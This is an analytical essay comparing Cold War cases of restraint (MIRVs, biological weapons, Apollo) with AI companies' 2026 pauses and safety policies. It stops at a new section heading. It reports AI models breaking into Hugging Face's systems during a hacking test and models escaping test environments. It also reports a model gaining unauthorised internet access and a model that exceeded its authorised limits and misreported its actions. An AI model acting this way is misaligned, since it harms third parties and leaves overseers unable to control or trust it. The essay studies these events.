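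Sharing peaceful nuclear technology also spread some of the danger. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

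## What did leaders do in missiles, biological weapons and space flight?

In November 1969, President Nixon made opposite choices about two weapons. On the 17th, his negotiators opened arms talks with the Soviet Union in Helsinki, under orders not to bring up a new kind of missile in which America was years ahead. On the 25th, he gave up biological weapons altogether, although the American program was just starting to succeed after 25 years of work. Since the same president made both choices, the difference must come from the weapons and the circumstances rather than his character. Space flight is a useful third case because the leading country's own people were in danger, as they would be with an unsafe AI.

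### Multiple-warhead missiles

A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) carries several nuclear warheads and can send each to a different target. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes MIRVs as a cheap way for America to double or triple its warheads without building more missiles. They could also overwhelm the defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. But they gave both sides a reason to strike first, because a missile with three warheads can destroy up to three enemy missiles, while an attacker with single-warhead missiles uses up at least one for each missile it destroys.

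In the summer of 1968, with arms talks apparently close, an assistant secretary of defense proposed postponing full flight tests of multiple-warhead missiles until the end of the year. His memorandum, *MIRV Testing*, estimated that this would cost the Air Force $5 million to $10 million and the Navy nothing, and that neither service would have to delay deploying the missiles. Waiting would also keep a ban possible. American intelligence thought it could detect flight tests from a distance, though some in the Pentagon doubted this. Once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell how many warheads a missile carried without very intrusive inspections.

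Postponing the tests of MIRV missiles would have been an unusually easy precaution. But an official in the Pentagon's research office objected that America could negotiate from a stronger position after the tests, and the tests went ahead. The Air Force launched the first missile of this kind on August 16, 1968, according to Hill Air Force Base's *Aug. 16 marks 50th anniversary of first Minuteman III launch* (2018). Four days later, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not begin for more than a year. So a postponement would not have produced an agreement in 1968, but Nixon would have taken office before anyone had tested a MIRV.

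The American lead was long. The first missiles entered service on August 19, 1970, according to Atomic Archive, and the Soviet Union did not begin its tests until 1973.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight tests | August 1968 | Summer 1973 | about 5 years |
| First missiles in service | August 1970 | 1974 | about 4 years |

In 1969, Gerard Smith, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop where they were, with no MIRVs (missiles carrying several separately targeted warheads) and no missile defences. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviets could put eight warheads on each of their largest missiles. Four hundred such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American Minuteman missile. Even some of the staff of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security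 adviser, liked the plan.

The military opposed the proposed moratorium. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Chairman Wheeler pointed out that the Soviets had broken the previous moratorium, on nuclear tests, without warning in 1961. Nixon forbade Smith to submit the proposal.

Congress still wanted a ban, so in April 1970 the White House proposed one that, in Kieninger's account, it had designed for the Soviets to refuse. The proposal would have banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required inspections on Soviet soil. America had already done most of its tests and could have kept building missiles for storage, while the Soviet Union, which had done none, could not have started testing. The Soviets responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. That would have stopped American production and given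 the Soviets time to test.

The arms agreement of May 1972, SALT I, limited the number of missile launchers on each side but not the number of warheads. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the administration's case for the agreement, lists as an advantage that it slowed Soviet programs without affecting MIRVs (multiple warheads on a single missile, each with its own target). In private, Nixon likewise asked what the military had tested since the agreement and said he did not want "any nonsense on slowing down needed testing", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*.

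The Soviets caught up sooner than American officials expected. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reports that before the Soviet tests of 1973, the United States thought the Soviets were five years away from a MIRV. Even after the tests, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger did not expect them to finish developing it before 1976, but they deployed it in 1974. Smith's agency had been almost exactly right about the Soviet buildup. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) found from Soviet documents that by 1978–79 the Soviets had almost 500 multiple-warhead missiles carrying more than 3,000 warheads.

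American officials then made the opposite mistake. In 1978, US intelligence projected that only about 17 of America's 1,000 silo-based missiles would survive a Soviet attack in 1988. It assumed that the newest Soviet missiles would typically miss by 220 to 280 metres, but Podvig puts the true figure at 350 to 400. By 1991, the Soviet Union had barely reached the ability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. America also still had more strategic warheads in total, many of them on submarines. Losing the MIRV lead therefore did less military harm than people feared, but the fear helped start another expensive round of the arms race.

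Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. The arms control specialist Michael Krepon doubts that Kissinger was being candid. He argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that Kissinger and everyone else involved knew what would follow. The 1969 forecast supports Krepon. Nixon and Kissinger had accepted the risk because the Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year and Congress was reluctant to pay for more American ones. They saw MIRVs as the way to make up for America's shrinking lead in missile numbers.

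A ban on MIRVs might have failed even if the Americans had made a serious offer. The Soviets had refused an American offer to freeze missile numbers in 1964, when they were far behind. Krepon thinks hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs. William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger, called the refusal to ban them the key decision of the negotiations, but doubted that Nixon could have won over both the Pentagon and Moscow.

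America's lead did lose its value in negotiations. After America finished testing in the summer of 1970, the Soviets would no longer accept a ban on tests alone, because it would have left only America with the weapon. In the spring of 1973, Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* discussed a freeze that would have required America to leave 200 of its Minuteman missiles without MIRVs. Some officials thought this was too much to give up. That May, Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while America kept the ones it had. Brezhnev flatly refused, and Kissinger later admitted in private that the American position was so cynical it embarrassed him. Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal once America is clearly winning, but the Soviets became less willing to stop developing MIRVs once America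 was clearly ahead.

### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s, both superpowers had advanced biological weapons, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). American intelligence knew little about the Soviet program, so nobody could say whether America was ahead, or by how long. When Nixon renounced the American offensive program, he acted from a position of strength mainly because he had nuclear weapons.

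Nixon's decision was still a large one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes a program that had finally produced results, and field trials in the Pacific had suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people over a very wide area. Nixon renounced both lethal and incapacitating germs without waiting for the Soviets to promise anything, and added toxins three months later. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its whole stock, though it continued research on defences.

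Nixon had little to lose by giving up biological weapons. Disease spreads unpredictably and takes days to disable an enemy, so it was a poor battlefield weapon. It also added little deterrence for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that America would never use germs and would answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Scientists who advised the government had also argued that biological weapons were cheap, so by developing them America was showing poorer countries how to threaten it.

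In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. Soon afterwards it secretly enlarged its own program, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug business. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people nearby. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

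American restraint may not have caused the Soviet expansion, although this looks like a clear case of a rival exploiting restraint. The Soviet program dated from the 1920s, and in the early 1970s Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders that genetic engineering would make much better weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed that the Americans had hidden their program. Sakharov had expected Stalin's government to react in much the same way to an American halt in work on the hydrogen bomb.

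Nixon's decision therefore shows that a leader can give up a working weapon without an agreement, and that a rival may take advantage. His reason for doing it matters more for AI than either fact. He could tolerate Soviet cheating, even undetected cheating, because nuclear weapons would deter an attack whether or not America had biological weapons. Oppenheimer's committee had also relied on America's nuclear stockpile when it advised against the hydrogen bomb.

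A country that fell behind in AI might not have such a substitute, especially if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. But there might be substitutes for particular AI techniques. If one way of training a model made its reasoning unreadable to human overseers, and another worked nearly as well and kept the reasoning readable, a leader would lose little by giving up the first, even if rivals used it.

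### Stopping after the Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Pure oxygen at high pressure filled the cabin, which contained much flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. The previous autumn, a manager at General Electric had warned NASA about the danger of fire.

NASA then redesigned the spacecraft, fitting a hatch that opened quickly, replacing flammable materials and changing the mixture of gases used in the cabin at launch. No American flew in space until Apollo 7 on October 11, 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. This is the closest of the three cases to what Amodei and Aschenbrenner have in mind for AI, because NASA stopped using a dangerous machine while engineers made it safer.

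NASA was probably ahead when it halted crewed flights after the Apollo 1 fire in January 1967. It had flown ten two-person Gemini missions in 1965 and 1966, while the Soviets had not sent anyone into space since March 1965. But NASA couldn't be sure it was leading the race to the Moon, because the Soviets kept their plans secret. It still had almost three years to meet President Kennedy's goal of a landing before the end of the decade.

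The halt also delayed the Moon program less than its length suggests, because NASA continued much of the work needed for a landing while astronauts stayed on the ground. It flew the Saturn V rocket for the first time in November 1967 and tested the lunar module in flight two months later, both without a crew.

The race probably contributed to the haste before the fire, but NASA still took its time afterwards. It had little choice, because three astronauts were dead, Congress was investigating, and a second fatal accident might have ended the program.

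### Soyuz 1

Three months after the fire, the Soviet Union launched its new Soyuz spacecraft with Vladimir Komarov aboard. All three uncrewed tests had gone badly. One craft went out of control in orbit, the second exploded on the launch pad, and the third came back with a hole burned through its heat shield. Soviet leaders still wanted a spectacular flight for the revolution's fiftieth anniversary year, with a second crew joining Komarov in orbit. One of Soyuz 1's solar panels failed to open, and controllers cancelled the second launch and ordered Komarov to return. His main parachute did not come out, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

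The race seems to have mattered most in this decision. The Soviets had been first with a satellite, a man in orbit and a spacewalk, but the Americans had overtaken them during Gemini. The Soviets gambled, as players who were behind tended to do in the experiment described earlier. But the anniversary would have put pressure on the engineers even without a rival.

After Komarov's death, the Soviets also stopped flying crews. Their next crewed flight was Soyuz 3 in late October 1968, 18 months later and only two weeks after Apollo 7. A leader and a follower had each lost a crew and stopped for almost the same length of time, so the pauses seem to have depended more on the accidents than on who was ahead.

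### Bringing forward the flight to the Moon

NASA planned to test its lunar module in Earth orbit on Apollo 8, but by the summer of 1968 the module was late and would not be ready until early 1969. In August, George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program, proposed sending Apollo 8 to the Moon without it, farther from the Earth than anyone had ever flown.

NASA officials knew that sending Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon was risky. The Saturn V had flown only twice, and on the second flight it had shaken violently and lost two engines. Apollo 7 could not show whether the Saturn V was safe. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* points out that it would use a smaller rocket. Without a lunar module, the Apollo 8 crew would also have no spare engine to bring them home from lunar orbit. James Webb, NASA's administrator, agreed to the plan but withheld final approval until Apollo 7 had flown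 successfully. Apollo 8 left on December 21, and its crew came home safely.

People disagree about how much the Soviets influenced the change to Apollo 8's mission. Frank Borman, its commander, remembered hearing that the CIA expected a Soviet flight around the Moon before the end of 1968, and in Smithsonian Magazine's *To Boldly Go* he gives this as the reason for the change. In October 1968, a CIA official claimed credit for the flight, citing the agency's intelligence support to NASA.

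The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history* concludes instead that the late lunar module was the main reason for the decision. Neither NASA's official records nor Low's diary mentions a Soviet flight as a reason, although Low could have written about the Soviet tests without revealing secrets because newspapers had reported on them. In April, the CIA had judged that a crewed Soviet flight was possible in late 1968 but more likely in 1969. Zond 5, the uncrewed Soviet craft that made such a flight look close, went around the Moon in September, after NASA had tentatively made its decision.

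The Space Review has the better evidence. Borman knew the reason his superiors gave him, which may not have been their main one, and the CIA official had an interest in making the agency look useful. The lack of a mention in the records isn't conclusive, however. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Low had told an assistant to destroy at least one memo and keep no copy, and that the CIA regularly briefed Webb on Soviet plans. Reports of a Soviet flight may well have made the plan easier to approve, even if Low would have proposed it without them.

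The race also mattered indirectly. NASA was short of time only because of Kennedy's deadline, which he had set to beat the Soviets. An organisation with a deadline can take risks to meet it without anyone mentioning the rival. Something similar could happen in an AI company that had promised a product by a certain date.

In the end, the follower was more careful. In November 1968, the next Soviet test craft, Zond 6, lost cabin pressure on its way back from the Moon and crashed. The Soviets had cosmonauts ready to fly but kept them on the ground, and Apollo 8 carried the first crew to the Moon.

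### What made leaders hold back?

| Decision | Had there been a visible accident? | What would caution have cost? | Did the leader fear losing ground? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRVs, 1968–72 | No | A short delay, almost nothing; a ban, its answer to growing Soviet missile numbers | Yes | Went ahead |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Only with a chemical weapon | Little, because of nuclear weapons | Not much | Gave them up |
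| Apollo after the fire, 1967 | Yes | Months, with a deadline almost three years away | Somewhat | Stopped |
| Apollo 8, 1968 | Yes, but NASA had redesigned the spacecraft | Possibly the deadline | Yes | Took the risk |

The length of the lead does not explain these choices. America's lead in MIRVs was four or five years, longer than its nuclear monopoly, yet it wouldn't give up even a few months of that lead. NASA stopped crewed flights for 20 months without knowing how far ahead it was. This is evidence against the idea that a two-year lead in AI would by itself make America careful.

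Accidents made the clearest difference in space flight, where both countries stopped because of them. They explain less about leaders' decisions on weapons. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near an Army proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and the public outcry helped bring about Nixon's review of chemical and biological weapons. But nerve gas is a chemical weapon, and Nixon kept America's chemical weapons while giving up the biological ones. MIRVs could do harm without any accident, by leading the Soviets to build their own several years later, so nobody in 1969 could point to a disaster.

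The value leaders placed on each technology fits the record better. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which he thought he would never use, but kept MIRVs, which he was counting on. His reasons for keeping MIRVs also show that a leader can be well ahead in one technology and still feel behind overall. An American president who saw China pulling ahead in ships or drones might want to use a long AI lead to compensate, which would leave little of it for safety.

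Leaders who feared losing ground took risks in the MIRV and Apollo 8 decisions, but the effect of that fear can't be separated from the value of the prize, because people worry more about losing a lead they value. Four decisions are too few to show which mattered more, and they are not independent. All four were made in one country within about five years, Nixon was responsible for two of them, and Wheeler cited a broken nuclear moratorium as a reason not to try another moratorium.

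Famous cases may also be unusual. Historians write about arms races and last-minute gambles, but an engineer who delays a test for a month gives them little to write about. A more representative sample would include many ordinary decisions by leaders in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, and might show more caution.

The most worrying detail of the Apollo case for AI is that NASA stopped only after a fire killed three people, even though it had been warned about fire. It could then learn from the burned capsule and try again. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leader stopping before an accident, based on ambiguous test results.

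## Have AI companies held back when they were ahead?

AI companies have several times withheld a system that no rival could match. Before 2026, they mostly delayed release while continuing their research, and they stopped waiting once a rival moved. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also interrupted some of their training, although neither had a long lead.

### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before the public could use ChatGPT. Its researchers described a system called Meena in January 2020, and in May 2021 the company demonstrated a successor, LaMDA. The developers wanted people to try their chatbot, but executives refused. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had said at least once that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. They also had a commercial reason to refuse, because a chatbot that invented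 facts could damage trust in Google's search engine. Two of the leading developers left in 2021 and founded a rival, Character.AI.

Google had kept its language model LaMDA from the public for 18 months when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In January 2023 the New York Times described internal slides in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. On February 6, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA.

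Anthropic's early restraint had more to do with being ahead. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to speed up the field by showing what was possible. It began offering Claude in March 2023, once the best public systems had come closer to matching it. By then ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users. Anthropic had continued its research during the delay but had given up customers and the chance to launch the first popular chatbot.

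OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it. No other company offered anything as good, so OpenAI could take its time. But according to the New York Times, some executives feared that another company would launch a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, so OpenAI quickly released ChatGPT, which used an older, weaker model. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before OpenAI's own release, and Bing's chatbot threatened some users.

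By 2025 OpenAI was testing its models much faster. In April, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to look for dangerous abilities. One GPT-4 tester said it had taken two months to find some of that model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. It was also releasing models more often, so each was a smaller step. But it had several close competitors by then, and competition very likely contributed to the faster testing.

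### Anthropic's promise to wait if it is ahead

In its written safety policy, Anthropic now makes one promise that depends on its lead. It seemed to promise more in the first version, from September 2023, which it called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if necessary, whatever its competitors did.

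Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

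Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- Tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials ended after more powerful models had arrived.
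- The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and was not going to impose the same safeguards on everyone.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable attackers impossible at present, and expects that it will require help from national security agencies.

The policy also argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards and the others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund mention that the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to pause.

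Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has an appendix on competitors. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

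A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. A model also counts as highly capable if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if an ordinary year multiplied the combined effect of more chips and better algorithms by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

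By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic may have been close to meeting this second test, since METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But it was far from meeting the condition about competitors, because other American companies were at most a few months behind and it could hardly have had clear evidence that none of them would soon catch up. A long American lead over China would not change this, because the clause also covers American competitors.

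If Anthropic did get far enough ahead, it would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close, and it could end the delay once it stopped believing that its lead was significant. The policy does not say how many months are significant, so Anthropic can decide how much of its lead to keep. With a nine-month lead over every competitor, it would stop for up to six months if it considered a three-month lead significant, but for only three months if it considered a six-month lead significant.

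Anthropic also promises that if all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk, it will match their precautions and delay until it can. Neither promise applies if several companies have similar capabilities and one of them is careless, which is when the race would be most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in such cases too, but it does not commit to one.

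Anthropic also decides whether the conditions hold. Its Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. An outside firm checks once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Outside experts may review its risk reports and publish their disagreements, which is a stronger check, but they cannot order a delay.

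Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with the new policy. They argue that a real pause would have shown everyone that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have moved governments to act. Reporting an unacceptable risk while carrying on, they say, would not have that effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies, and think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes no company can act alone.

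They came to see the change more favorably after studying it, particularly because the new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. Losing the promise worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. They think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it would abandon under pressure. That is probably true, but it is poor support for the idea that a leader will use its lead to slow down. Anthropic withdrew the promise before reaching the capability levels at which it would have been hard to keep. It can rewrite the new promise in the same way, and it revised the policy four times between February and July.

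### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not commit OpenAI to waiting if it is ahead. It does allow OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that the world would already face much of the danger, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less of it.

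Four conditions limit this. OpenAI has to confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its own rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more careful than the rival.

OpenAI's exception resembles the one in Anthropic's older policy. OpenAI starts with strict requirements and may drop some if a careless rival appears, while Anthropic now starts with weaker ones and adds to them when it is clearly ahead. A lead would help under both policies. OpenAI cannot use its exception until someone else has a dangerous system, so a two-year lead could keep its full safeguards in place for two years. But those safeguards don't have to include a delay, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, would decide for itself whether its policy's conditions were met.

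### A model for defenders only

The clearest use of a lead in 2026 was Anthropic's decision in April to offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its advantage in finding them was less clear.

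This kind of restraint is most useful while nobody else offers the same ability. If another company had released an equally capable hacking model in May, keeping Mythos from the public would have protected very little. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders had about two months before the public got this safeguarded model, and about five before a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could do similar work.

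Aschenbrenner includes this defensive use of an AI lead in his list of ways to spend spare time. But the restriction applied to outside users, so Anthropic could continue its own research. It gave up sales and perhaps some publicity but kept its technical lead.

### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI slowed down in August after its own agents had caused harm. In July, in the attack described earlier, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on August 7, after early tests of an upcoming model, Astra, OpenAI slowed work on it, saying it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Critical is the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework and requires stricter precautions inside the company.

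On August 18, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cited the attack and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after that, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said that the delay would affect later ones.

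OpenAI used the two-week pause partly to improve its monitoring. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that the new system is supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it watches. Aschenbrenner had allowed for monitoring that used as much as the work itself, so the new system uses less than he feared, but it will continue to slow OpenAI long after the pause.

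About a month later, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. This pause was three days shorter than the one in August, but it covered evaluation as well as training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

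During this second pause OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to offer in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor in one test of whether it stayed within its authorised limits and another of whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

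Many customers would also object to an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold GPT-6.1. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Even so, it gave up a planned launch at a bad time. In the second quarter its revenue had risen 18 per cent to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, and 刘 reports that some shareholders were disappointed by OpenAI's growth.

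On the day the decision became public, OpenAI also published guidelines for its training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule could make future pauses less dependent on accidents, because developers would have to justify each run before continuing it. But OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration and was still working on the framework.

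### Anthropic's delays in November

On November 30 Amodei announced several measures, and some headlines described them all as a delayed release. The six-week delay, from November to January, was for security and alignment work and applied to a model that did not yet exist. Smaller-scale research continued, so forecasters expect the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that it did so because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. The limit on staff probably came closest of these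 measures to slowing research directly, because employees use new models to help make better ones. The 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help with capability research makes a short version of that limit a regular practice, at least as an experiment.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves may slow capability progress more than the six-week delay, because the staff would otherwise have kept improving the next models during the six weeks and afterwards.

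Anthropic was near the front, but not far ahead. In mid-November, its Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places among public models in Artificial Analysis's ranking. Amodei stressed how much the company was risking by delaying, rather than presenting the delay as something a comfortable lead allowed. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

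Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic was risking by pausing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company might have finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the statement so publicly that an employee would expose a fake pause. In August, some people similarly wondered whether safety was becoming a convenient excuse for OpenAI training runs that had gone badly. Anthropic has since given METR, the research group SecureBio, and the consultancy Accenture access similar to that of employees, so they could at least check whether it was using its chips as it said.

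### A lead, an accident or public pressure?

| Decision in 2026 | Immediate reason | Length | Was the company ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected users | A jump in hacking ability | About 2 months, until a similar model came out | Yes, in hacking |
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack and tests of Astra | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Not clearly |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's access to the internet | 11 days | Not clearly |
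| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Poor results in two alignment tests | Permanent, with a successor in November | Not clearly |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Security and alignment below its new standard | At least 6 weeks | Narrowly, if at all |
| Anthropic's hold on new releases | Weak filters against misuse | Until the filters improve | Narrowly, if at all |
| Anthropic's wait before research use | A trial of a possible speed limit | 14 days for each model | Narrowly, if at all |

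Only the Mythos decision clearly depended on a lead. Accidents best explain OpenAI's two pauses, which resemble NASA's pause after the Apollo 1 fire.

Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes it the best example of a company slowing its training before an accident rather than after one. But the delay followed a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from test environments, according to CyberScoop. These incidents probably made the danger easier for Amodei's staff and investors to believe. In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown partly because AI had, he wrote, been advancing drastically fast since about that summer.

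The discovery of weaknesses in cryptography may also have made security more urgent. Nolan reports that rumours circulated in the days before the announcement that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They are withholding their methods. A company whose models can find such weaknesses has good reason to guard the weights before training a stronger model, however long its lead is. There is no evidence that the discovery caused the delay, and Amodei does not mention it as a cause in his account.

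Public pressure was also strong. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, less than two weeks before the announcement. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Voters had shown their anger at AI in the midterm elections, and the Democrats, who won the House, had promised to make regulation a priority. A voluntary delay might help Anthropic influence the new laws. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 came at a similar moment, the day before the heads of the leading companies signed the White House Accord.

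It is impossible to say how much any of this mattered. A company that wanted to be careful and one that wanted to look careful might both have delayed, though they would differ in how much they were willing to lose. Karpf had observed in September that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. The shares rose about 7 per cent when trading opened after the November announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed, with some good decisions that required sacrifices, some bad ones and some that circumstances forced on the company.

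Anthropic has also explained why it would not stop for long by itself. Stephen Downes, in a commentary on Amodei's September essay, repeats the company's warning that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Roger Dearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the reasoning with rough numbers. Suppose a company believes that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. Stopping and letting the others win would then be a bad bet.

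The size of a company's lead matters here because it affects the chance of being overtaken during a pause. Suppose a long pause would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 90 per cent if the company stays first. With a 10 per cent chance of being overtaken, the overall chance of a good outcome is 87 per cent, so the company should pause. With a 50 per cent chance of being overtaken, it falls to 75 per cent, so the company should carry on. Pausing and carrying on are equally good when the chance of being overtaken is one in three.

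On these numbers, a longer lead would make the company more willing to pause. But the numbers depend on the company's belief that it is safer than its rivals, and its rivals may believe the same about themselves. Each would then try to get ahead to stop the others from doing so, using up time it might have spent on safety.

The delays of 2026 are some evidence against Aschenbrenner's view that a developer with a lead of only two months will not slow down at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted important work for weeks while they had close rivals. But they kept enough research going to limit how much progress they lost, and neither has yet given up several months to check a system that seemed to be working.

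## Is seeking a lead safer than seeking an agreement with China?

America can slow down alone only until China catches up. An agreement that slowed both countries would have no such limit, and America wouldn't need to be ahead to sign one. Aschenbrenner thinks such a treaty would collapse because the incentive to cheat is too strong. His critics think pursuing a long lead is more dangerous, because China has no reason to believe that America would use it to proceed cautiously.

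### What an American lead looks like from Beijing

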